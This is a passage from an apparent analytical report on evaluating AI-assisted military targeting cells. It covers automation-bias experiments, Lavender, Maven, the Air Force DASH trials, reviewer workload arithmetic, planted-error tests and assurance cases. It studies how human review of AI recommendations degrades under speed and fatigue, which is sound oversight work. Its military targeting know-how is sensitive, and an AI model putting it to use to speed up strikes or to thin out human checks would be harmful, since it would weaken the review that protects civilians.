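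Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed by it. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

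However, about half of the advice was right, so a changed answer could be a correction. The participants who did poorly in practice provide better evidence on calibration. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes prompted by AI advice corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, although people with that knowledge probably differ from others in other ways too.

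The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. An experienced image analyst who gives up a sound judgement because the software disagrees loses much more than someone who swaps one guess for another, so the experiment is a weak guide to how often analysts would do so.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the visible features.

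The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the civilians (143 of 1,592). They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets are less prone to automation bias than the civilians but no more willing to accept good advice.

#### What the percentages measure

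The study also contains a regression, a statistical analysis that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, roughly twice the earlier figures. These estimates are higher mainly because the regression uses only the 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. The earlier figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice.

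A rough calculation confirms this. If half the advice was wrong, cadets accepted wrong advice in 20 of the about 258 rounds where they received it (7.8%), and civilians in 143 of about 796 (18.0%). These higher rates are more useful to an assessor, who wants to know how often people accept a wrong recommendation when they get one.

The same correction gives a strange result for algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting right advice in 229 of about 258 rounds (89%). This is probably because Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer after right advice as having rejected it, including people whose first answer was already right. The number of rounds supports this explanation. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice. The actual total of 1,592 is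 too high to cover only rounds where the advice contradicted the participant.

A fairer measure would use only those disagreements. The published figures do not include their number, but practice scores allow an estimate. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, the results look like this:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
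|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Followed wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer | about 10% | about 35% |
| Kept first answer after right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Kept a wrong first answer despite right advice | about 50% | about 80% |

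On these estimates, the cadets did better on both measures. The bottom row is sensitive to the accuracy of the cadets' first answers. If time pressure had reduced that accuracy to 65%, their figure would be about 68%. Even so, the nearly equal rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse to good advice, and they don't show that either group rejected nearly half of it. The raw data would settle how much good advice each group rejected.

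#### What the cadets' results can tell a headquarters

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is probably real, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may have helped. But West Point also selects its students, and in the regression neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, so Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little. However, people who have caught a chatbot in a mistake since 2022 may respond differently to advice from an AI.

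The experiment also favored participants who ignored the advice. Because the advice was right only about half the time, a participant who ignored all of it would have shown no automation bias and would have been no less accurate on average, if their own answers were at least as good. In the imagined cell, where 95% of recommendations are right, ignoring the software would be a serious mistake.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibration, but in the experiment, advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets were responding to a claim about accuracy, which is sensible in a headquarters only if the supplier's claim is true.

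The participants were also not serving staff, and ten decisions of a few seconds each cannot show how people rely on advice after a month of night shifts. Participants answered before they saw the advice, which may have protected them from relying on it too much, whereas reviewers in the cell see the software's label first. The design could not measure errors of omission because participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice.

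To measure omissions, the cell has to compare operators who use the software with people who work without it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes 2024 experiments in which participants in a simulated battle decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The cell could take 20 images, each with a protected site that the software has failed to mark, and show them to one group with the software and another without it. If the group without the software found 16 of the sites and the group with it found 11, the missing labels would probably explain the difference.

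### Experiments with serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study.

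The result usefully corrects the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, and both could be too high. If participants approved 70% of the strikes that software recommended and 80% of those that officers recommended, they would be more sceptical of the software but might still approve many bad strikes. To rule out automation bias, an experiment has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many participants accept.

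After Schneier (2026) published the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, one reader objected that Israeli operators had reportedly approved suggestions from Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later coverage in the Washington Post, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. Even if the reports are accurate, they don't contradict the experiment, because someone sceptical of a machine may still approve its suggestions quickly if a superior expects a certain number of targets by evening.

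American research on serving officers has focused mainly on their attitudes. Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed.

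Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. International regulation raised trust, but an adversary's adoption of the same technology made no clear difference.

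The survey shows what officers want from military AI, which is useful to its buyers, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a recommendation on a screen. The officers knew how many civilians each technology had killed, whereas a reviewer in the cell has to decide before anyone knows. Officers may also endorse the use of systems they don't trust, as Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*.

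The West Point study shows a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. On its scale of trust in AI, cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The trust score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A trust questionnaire is still worth adding to a test because it can reveal a mismatch. If reviewers say they distrust the software but accept nearly everything it proposes, something other than trust is driving their decisions, and the assessor should find out what.

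### When a better system makes people less careful

People tend to check a machine less the more often they find it right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If 5% of the cell's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who handles 50 a day sees two or three wrong ones daily. At 0.5%, the reviewer sees one about every four days. Every check between those errors confirms the recommendation, so skipping a check seems harmless.

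An upgrade can therefore leave a headquarters worse off. Suppose a new version cuts the cell's wrong recommendations from 50 to 20 a day, but reviewers become less careful and accept 60% of the wrong ones instead of 20%. Twelve errors then get through each day, up from ten. The upgrade reduces the number that get through only if reviewers catch more than half of the wrong recommendations.

*From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary (Pfaff, 2026), repeats a stronger claim by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. This goes too far as a general rule, because if only five recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, even reviewers who accepted everything would let through five errors. The claim is more convincing when conditions change suddenly. If the first snow of winter raised the number of wrong recommendations to 100 a day and reviewers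 kept accepting 60% of them, 60 errors would get through before anyone adjusted.

#### Skills that fade

Pfaff also argues that people who rely on AI may lose skills, especially mental ones, and struggle to regain them when needed. He does not measure this loss in soldiers, and one of the studies he cites concerns people who wrote essays with an AI assistant, a very different task from reading satellite images. The risk is still plausible, because a reviewer who always sees a label beside the image gets little practice at identifying a building without one, and a newcomer may never learn how.

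Lost skill could in turn increase automation bias. In the nine-country experiment, the participants who were worst at identifying aircraft were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. If a system labels a school as "barracks", a reviewer who can no longer recognise a school from above has little basis for rejecting the label.

The cell can directly measure how well reviewers work without the software by testing them on a set of images when they arrive and a comparable set every three months. If the average score falls, say from 85% to 72%, they need regular unaided practice. They also need it in case the software fails. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, advise armed forces to keep fallback procedures that do not depend on AI. Such procedures are useful only if enough people can still carry them out.

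### Remedies

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. One way is to have reviewers record their own judgement before the software shows its label, so that they have to look at the image and any disagreement becomes visible. Doing this for all 1,000 recommendations would take a lot of time, so the cell could require it for buildings in towns and a random sample of the rest. It helps little, however, if the reviewer and the software rely on the same outdated picture.

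Explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli study, more detail made participants as willing to act on the software's information as on an officer's, which helps only if the information is right. Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Balis and O'Neill add that an explanation is a story about a decision and may be untrue even when it is compelling.

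The assessor should therefore check whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose that, with explanations, the cell's reviewers reject 20% of the right recommendations instead of 40%, but accept 40% of the wrong ones instead of 20%. The cell then loses 190 right recommendations instead of 380, but accepts 20 wrong ones instead of 10. The reviewers would probably say they found the explanations helpful. Dates and sources are more promising than explanations because the reviewer can check them.

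Planted errors could measure vigilance and help maintain it. The assessor would add recommendations known to be wrong to the ordinary queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. With one planted error per day for each of the 20 reviewers, the cell would collect 400 results in 20 days. If reviewers accepted 20% of them, the true acceptance rate would probably lie between about 16% and 24%. The 50 wrong recommendations of a single day would give a much wider range of about 11% to 33%. Both ranges assume independent decisions, which is optimistic when the same 20 people make all of them.

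Nobody seems to have published a trial of planted errors with targeting staff, so the effect on reviewers' vigilance is uncertain. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases, or become so suspicious that they reject more sound recommendations. Adding cases known to be correct would discourage unwarranted rejections, because reviewers would also be told which of these they had rejected. The software must remove every planted case before the list reaches the lawyer, and each should have coordinates that no weapon can act on, in case the removal fails.

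Training probably works best when it covers the particular system and gives people practice on its typical mistakes. Training can also make reliance worse, as it did before the Patriot shootdowns, when crews had been taught to trust the software. In the cell, reviewers could work through 100 past recommendations, half of them wrong, and see the right answer after each. The assessor would then test them on new cases at the usual error rate, because a habit of rejecting half of all recommendations would be harmful in normal work.

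### Trust in the organisation and the limits of reliability

These tests concern the operator, but an operator's trust also depends on people and rules elsewhere. Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into five "trust points": the purpose for which a force uses the system, the data, how the system processes that data, the output, and the organisation around the system. They consider the organisation the most difficult and arguably the most critical. Unless procedures and authority change along with the software, the force will only digitise its old way of working.

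They describe the five points as multiplicative, so if trust in one is zero, overall trust is zero. Trust of 0.9 at each point would give 0.59 overall, though they offer no scale for measuring it. The idea is more useful for diagnosing problems. If reviewers reject 40% of sound recommendations, they may doubt the database or expect their superiors to blame them for any mistake, and a more accurate image recogniser would solve neither problem.

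One of their examples shows how an organisation can create trust. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army restored it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. This gave the supervisor a strong reason to get the packing right, and the random choice made the jump a real test of the machine's work. Targeting has no good equivalent because the people who supply and run the software are not at risk from the attacks it recommends.

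Balis and O'Neill write mainly for forces that may trust AI too little to use it well, although they also warn against a habit of "trust and forget". Pfaff is more concerned with what could justify trust. He accepts past reliability as a reasonable basis when a model classifies objects, since someone can check whether a vehicle was a tank. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan or a prediction of the enemy's intentions is right. Even the outcome may not show this, because the best available plan may fail and one based on faulty reasoning may succeed.

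If Pfaff (2026) is right, the table of right and wrong advice works for the cell's building labels but not for many of the courses of action a language model drafts. Judging a plan by whether it agrees with an officer's experience doesn't solve this, because *Fighting with Data* argues that doing so can reinforce the officer's existing biases. Pfaff proposes judging instead how well the people and the software together fit their environment, meaning whether they present the relevant facts clearly, form plausible explanations and revise them as new information arrives.

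"Fit" is a vaguer standard than an error rate, and a commander who likes a system could easily declare that it fits. The standard is more useful when the assessor ties it to observable behavior. Even if nobody can say which of three plans is best, every plan makes factual assumptions that can be checked. The assessor can give the staff an AI-drafted plan that depends on crossing a certain bridge, then send them a routine report that the bridge is down. The assessor then records whether the staff notice, how long they take, and whether they change the plan or only the route. These results indicate how closely the staff are checking the software's work.

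## Testing people and system together at wartime pace

An image recogniser, a language model and a team of reviewers can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together. A test of the recogniser measures how often its flags are right, but not whether anyone has time to read them. In a war the software's output rises but the staff stays the same size, so each person has less time per case. Eventually the reviewers still press "pass" or "reject" but no longer check much. To find out when that happens, an assessor has to run the whole cell at the pace it would face in war.

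### The load on twenty reviewers

In the imagined cell, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts provide 240 hours of work a day. With 1,000 recommendations a day, they have 14.4 minutes for each, which is enough to open a recent image and look the building up in a local directory. If 1,000 recommendations arrived every hour, 20 reviewers working at once would have 72 seconds for each. If half of them worked nights, the ten on duty would have 36 seconds.

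The number of errors that reviewers accept can grow faster than the load. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong at either pace, and reviewers accept 20% of the wrong ones when they have 14.4 minutes for each recommendation but 70% when they have 1.2. At the slower pace, 50 of the 1,000 recommendations each day are wrong, and ten of those get through. At the faster pace, the software sends 12,000 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, 600 of them wrong, and 420 get through. That is 42 times as many accepted errors for 12 times the load, even though the software is just as accurate.

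Someone other than the reviewers may have the least time. In the earlier example, the reviewers passed 580 recommendations a day to one military lawyer, who would have about 74 seconds for each in a 12-hour shift. The lawyer is therefore as rushed on an ordinary day as the reviewers would be at 1,000 recommendations an hour. If the reviewers passed on the same share at that pace, the lawyer would have about six seconds for each. Hiring more reviewers would not give the lawyer more time, so the assessor should work out the time available to every person on the map.

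### Why the average misleads

Recommendations rarely arrive evenly, so the daily average of 14.4 minutes available for each one doesn't show how little time reviewers have during a surge. If 400 of the day's 1,000 recommendations arrive in the hour after a satellite pass, reviewers can spend only three minutes on each to keep up. If they take ten minutes instead, they finish 120 in that hour and leave 280 waiting. The last of those waits more than two hours, by which time a mobile launcher may have left.

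Queues also form without a rush, because some cases take longer than others. When work arrives at random and its length varies, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

S is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of time a reviewer is busy. If reviews take 10 of the 14.4 minutes available, ρ is 0.69 and the average wait is about 23 minutes. If they take 13 minutes, ρ is 0.90 and the wait is about two hours, even though reviewers are idle about 10% of the time. The formula assumes that unfinished work carries over from one shift to the next, so a one-day trial would show shorter delays.

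It also assumes that each reviewer has a separate queue. If all 20 shared one queue, the average wait with 13-minute reviews would fall to about four minutes, because a free reviewer could take the next case while a colleague worked on a hard one. A change like this requires few resources and might help more than a better model.

Fatigue also makes the average misleading. Reviewers might miss 10% of protected sites in the first eight hours of a shift and 25% in the last four. The average would be 15%, but a test held early in the shift would show 10%, and reviewers facing a rush at the end would miss 25%.

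Following up warnings also takes time. Suppose the software marks 600 of the 1,000 recommendations as resting on an old image, and each warning takes 20 minutes to follow up. That would use 12,000 of the 14,400 minutes and leave 2.4 minutes for each review. Reviewers would have to dismiss most of the warnings unread, including the few that matter. Just Security makes the related point that operators may find it hard to tell when a system's output is unreliable, particularly at greater speed and scale. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. It would help to know how many other alerts they received that week, because bypassing an alert when there are only a few is a different failure from bypassing one when there are thousands.

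### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence that a small staff can work at this pace comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises through which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes how soldiers practised finding possible targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. The exercises progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in American military history.

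The Corps ran the exercises itself. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They studied how the Corps and its suppliers built the software, and they report no error rate for either cell, so "performance" could mean the number of targets processed, the time taken or something else. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco reports a hundredfold difference in the number of staff.

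Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. For a staff of 20, that allows 1.2 minutes of one person's time per decision, the same as in the imagined cell. If three people had to look at each target, they would have 24 seconds apiece. The Corps held an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour" in June 2023, but its own account, the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, describes it as a way to ensure that the Corps' data were ready, so the name isn't evidence that anyone made 1,000 good decisions in an hour. The same account presents completing the approval and review of a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. The hourly goal may be realistic if most decisions are to dismiss obvious false alarms, which takes seconds, but a decision about a target beside a school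 takes longer.

Probasco also reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it, and that operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. People can evidently supervise such software well under some conditions. However, those soldiers had the suppliers' engineers working beside them during exercises, and a new user at another headquarters may not have that help.

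The first day of the war in Iran showed that a headquarters can produce strikes at a high rate. CSIS calls that day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total is little evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than the Army, from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software companies and a military team spend about two weeks building tools for officers who manage air battles. The team that runs the experiments is also responsible for developing the Air Force's future battle management system, so it has an interest in good results.

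| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Planning about seven times as fast with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for people | Accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% usable for the best tool, 48% for people |

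The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first DASH event, held in Las Vegas. Breaking Defense (2025) reports the Air Force's claim of a sevenfold gain.

#### More options than anyone can read

In DASH 2, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Developers watched crews work unaided and built their software around what they saw. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

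That is 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours, so in practice the software has to choose a few to display, and their quality matters far more than that of the whole set. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the department says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. If a tool displayed three options at random, the chance that at least one was invalid would be 66% if 70% of its options were valid, and 27% if 90% were. A good ranking would do better than a random choice, but the published results do not include a test of the ranking.

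Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team, was more cautious than the official article. At a conference that September, he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. His remark is consistent with the claim that the software was about as accurate as people, because people's plans were not all viable either. Air Force researchers also measured the operators' workload, but the department's article omits the measurements, which would be valuable to an assessor.

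#### What 97% against 48% means

The most striking comparison came from DASH 3, in which operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, gives figures of 97% and 48% for plans judged "viable and tactically valid".

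Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the best tool had converted all of its documents and spreadsheets into a form the software could use.

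The test therefore compared the best of several tools, working from carefully prepared data, with typical operators working from a stack of unfamiliar paper. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results also tends to overstate its advantage, since part of its lead may be luck. A fairer test would give the operators the same prepared data in a searchable form and run the winning tool again on new problems. The tool might well keep its advantage, because software recalls 20 pages better than a tired officer does. But these results don't show how much of the gap of 49 percentage points came from better planning and how much from easier access to the information.

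Other features of DASH 3 also limit how far its results apply to war. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. The Air Force graded the plans itself, and neither account says whether the graders knew which plans came from software. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the team's own model, producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Some of the compromises had good reasons, though. Certifying new software for classified networks can take months, and using unclassified data let six companies take part.

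The biggest gap concerns how people and software perform together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and that this increased her trust in the system. An assessor would want to know how often she and her colleagues found the faults in such plans when they had an hour, and how often when they had two minutes. People using a tool can do worse than the tool alone if they change good plans, and no better if they change nothing.

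Later exercises have added little public data. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that a related Air Force experiment led to faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. Henley (2026) describes another two-week DASH event, in which AI again sped up the work of a mixed crew, this time led by a Space Force member. Neither summary includes an error rate, so the published evidence about speed is much better than the evidence about wrong decisions.

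### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Israel's Lavender, which scores individuals as possible threats, is the case people most often cite of human approval becoming a formality. Early reports, beginning with an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024, described operators approving its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds each, a rate of up to 180 an hour per person. On this account, haste caused the wrong strikes, and longer reviews would have prevented some of them.

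Kahn and colleagues, who doubt those reports, write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If a commander decides that a score of 70 is enough to treat someone as a fighter, a reviewer who spends an hour confirming a score of 71 has followed the rules without protecting anyone. This explanation appears in a footnote and rests on one Washington Post article, so it is not strong evidence that the early reports were wrong. The early reports are also limited because they depend on the accounts of unnamed intelligence officers.

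The two explanations may both be right, because the threshold also sets the workload. Suppose that at a threshold of 90 the software flags 500 people a day, 50 of them wrongly, and that at a threshold of 70 it flags 2,000, 500 of them wrongly. A staff with 14,400 minutes of review time a day would have about 29 minutes for each person at the higher threshold and about seven at the lower one. A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 gives the reviewers ten times as many mistakes to catch and a quarter of the time to check each person.

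Records of how long operators looked at each name and which threshold was in force on each date could settle the dispute, but neither seems to be public. In the imagined cell, an assessor can separate the two causes by varying only the time allowed in one trial and only the threshold in another. If extra time changes nothing, the reviewers probably lack independent information or believe that a high score is enough to decide.

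### Whether approval amounts to control

Congress took up the same question on 16 September 2026. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whose record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented an armed force or a supplier, so the hearing is better evidence of critics' concerns than of how a targeting cell works.

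An assessor can quantify the witnesses' concern by comparing how often reviewers accept right and wrong recommendations. Suppose that reviewers given 14.4 minutes accept 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A right recommendation is then three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the review helps screen out errors. If they accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones when given 1.2 minutes, the ratio falls to 1.3. At a ratio of one, reviewers would accept wrong recommendations as often as right ones, and their approval would be no evidence that a recommendation was right.

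*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to the two congressional armed services committees, asks that the people who approve strikes have enough time and information for genuine judgement. The request is sensible, but "enough" has to be defined with a number, and the only way to find that number is to run trials at different speeds.

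A more specific House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch many mistakes by an image recogniser, but it might not have saved the school at Minab. The outdated label came from a database that people had compiled by hand, so a commander could have complied with the law by checking that database. The requirement would be stronger if it called for a recent source that does not depend on the same record.

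### Designing an exercise that finds weaknesses

Exercises often serve to train staff or to show a system to senior officers, which gives organisers a reason to keep them running smoothly. An exercise meant to find weaknesses should put the cell under enough pressure that something fails. People who neither built the software nor command the cell should run the exercise and record what fails first. Reviewers need a promise that nobody will use their individual scores against them, or they will work more carefully than usual during the exercise.

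#### Raising the pace until checking stops

The assessor can run the same cell at several speeds, with similar cases in each run. The results might look like this:

| Recommendations per hour | Minutes for each | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 14.4 | 20% | 40% |
| 250 | 4.8 | 24% | 38% |
| 500 | 2.4 | 45% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 70% | 10% |

In this example the reviewers cope with three times their normal load and then deteriorate quickly. A single run at 250 an hour would have suggested that the cell had plenty of capacity, and one at 1,000 would have shown that it failed but not the pace at which it began to fail. The last column shows why a commander who watches only the output might miss the problem. As the pace rises, the reviewers reject fewer sound targets and pass far more targets of both kinds, sound and unsound, so output looks best in the hour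 when review is worst.

The flow should include rushes and quiet periods, along with the messages and interruptions of an ordinary day. Each run should last at least a full shift and continue through the handover to the next, because a two-hour demonstration is too short to reveal fatigue or holds that expire at a change of shift.

#### Planting errors

The assessor can base planted errors on the unsafe actions and scenarios on the map. For example, the assessor can give a school an old "barracks" label, remove the date from a summary, or let the strike planners work from a list exported an hour too early. Some of these errors test the reviewers and others test the handovers, so the assessor has to follow each one to the final strike list.

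The timing of the errors matters too. The assessor might plant 40 in quiet hours and 40 comparable ones during rushes or late in the shift. If reviewers missed eight of the first group and 20 of the second, the difference would be too large to blame on chance and would point to workload rather than a lack of skill. Pooling the results would hide that difference and show only that the cell missed 35% of the errors.

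#### Taking the system away

Halfway through, the assessor should switch off part of the software without notice. A complete failure is easy to see, so the main measures are how long the staff take to resume work and how many mistakes they then make. A partial failure can be more dangerous. If the image feed freezes but the screen keeps showing the last picture, reviewers may continue for hours without noticing, so the most important measure is how long it takes somebody to detect the failure.

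These systems are attractive because they reduce the staff a headquarters needs, but smaller staffs find it harder to cope when they lose the system. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, they cannot return to the old method without it, because the other 1,980 are no longer there. Such a headquarters needs a plan to do much less, such as handling only targets that threaten its own troops. The exercise should test whether the staff know that plan and whether the commander accepts the lower output.

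#### A comparison group

An exercise needs a group working without AI to show whether the software improved anything. The simplest fair design uses two teams and two scenarios of similar difficulty. One team has the software in the first scenario and the other has it in the second, so differences in talent between the teams largely cancel out. Both teams should receive the same documents in an equally convenient form. If the headquarters cannot spare 40 reviewers, two teams of ten could each handle half the flow of documents.

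Evaluators need to report speed alongside decision quality, including both errors per decision and total errors. Suppose the team with AI approves 500 targets, 15 of them wrong, while the other team approves 60, three of them wrong. The team with AI has the lower error rate, 3% against 5%, but would carry out five times as many wrongful strikes. Which result is better depends partly on how many of the additional 428 valid targets the force needed to hit, and a commander should have to answer that question before praising the speed.

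Questions with a known answer, such as whether a building is a school, are simple to score. Plans need human graders, who should see them all in the same layout, with no clue to who or what produced them. The graders can also mark how serious each fault is, since "not viable" covers both a plan with the wrong radio frequency and a plan that runs out of fuel over the sea.

Even a well-designed exercise differs from war because the participants know that nobody will die. That may make them more willing to approve a doubtful strike, or the presence of observers may make them more careful. Comparing their decisions with logs from real shifts can help evaluators tell which is happening.

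### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the cell goes through 300 trials with no wrong approvals. The true rate of wrong approvals could still be close to 1%. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of 1% is only just implausible. With the cell's 1,000 recommendations a day, that rate would mean ten wrong approvals daily.

As a rough rule, after *n* independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one recommendation in 10,000 leads to a wrong approval would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, a month of the cell's entire work, and somebody would have to determine the right answer for each. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

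This result depends heavily on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials involve only 30 buildings, each shown ten times with the same label and image, they are closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the failure rate could be nearly 10%. The same problem arises if one unusually careful crew did all the work, or if every trial took place in clear weather.

Most ordinary cases also contain no error for the reviewers to miss. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, 300 of them contain only about 15 errors, and catching all 15 is consistent with a long-run miss rate of up to 18%. Planted errors make much better use of the reviewers' time. If reviewers caught all of 300 varied, independent planted errors, their true miss rate would probably be below 1%. With 50 wrong recommendations a day, they would then approve no more than one every two days on average, provided that the planted errors were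 as hard to spot as the real ones and the cell worked at the same pace.

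## Deciding whether to use the system, and watching it in service

The assessor's tests of the imagined cell have produced mixed results. The image recogniser works in clear weather but fails in snow, and the reviewers can keep up at one pace but not at another. Someone now has to decide whether the cell may use the software, for which tasks and at what speed.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For the cell, the claim might be that the software can propose fixed military buildings on the coastal plain, making up to 1,000 recommendations a day, and that no more than one protected site a month will reach the approved list.

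Writing down a number like that is uncomfortable, but the cell will make such errors at some rate whether or not anyone does, and no one could ever demonstrate a rate of zero.

The assessor then lists what has to be true for the claim to hold. Suppose the cell's tests gave these results:

| What has to be true | Evidence | Known gap | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser can identify military buildings | Right on 92% of clear images and 30% of snowy ones | No test images from the mountains | Plain only, and no flags in snow |
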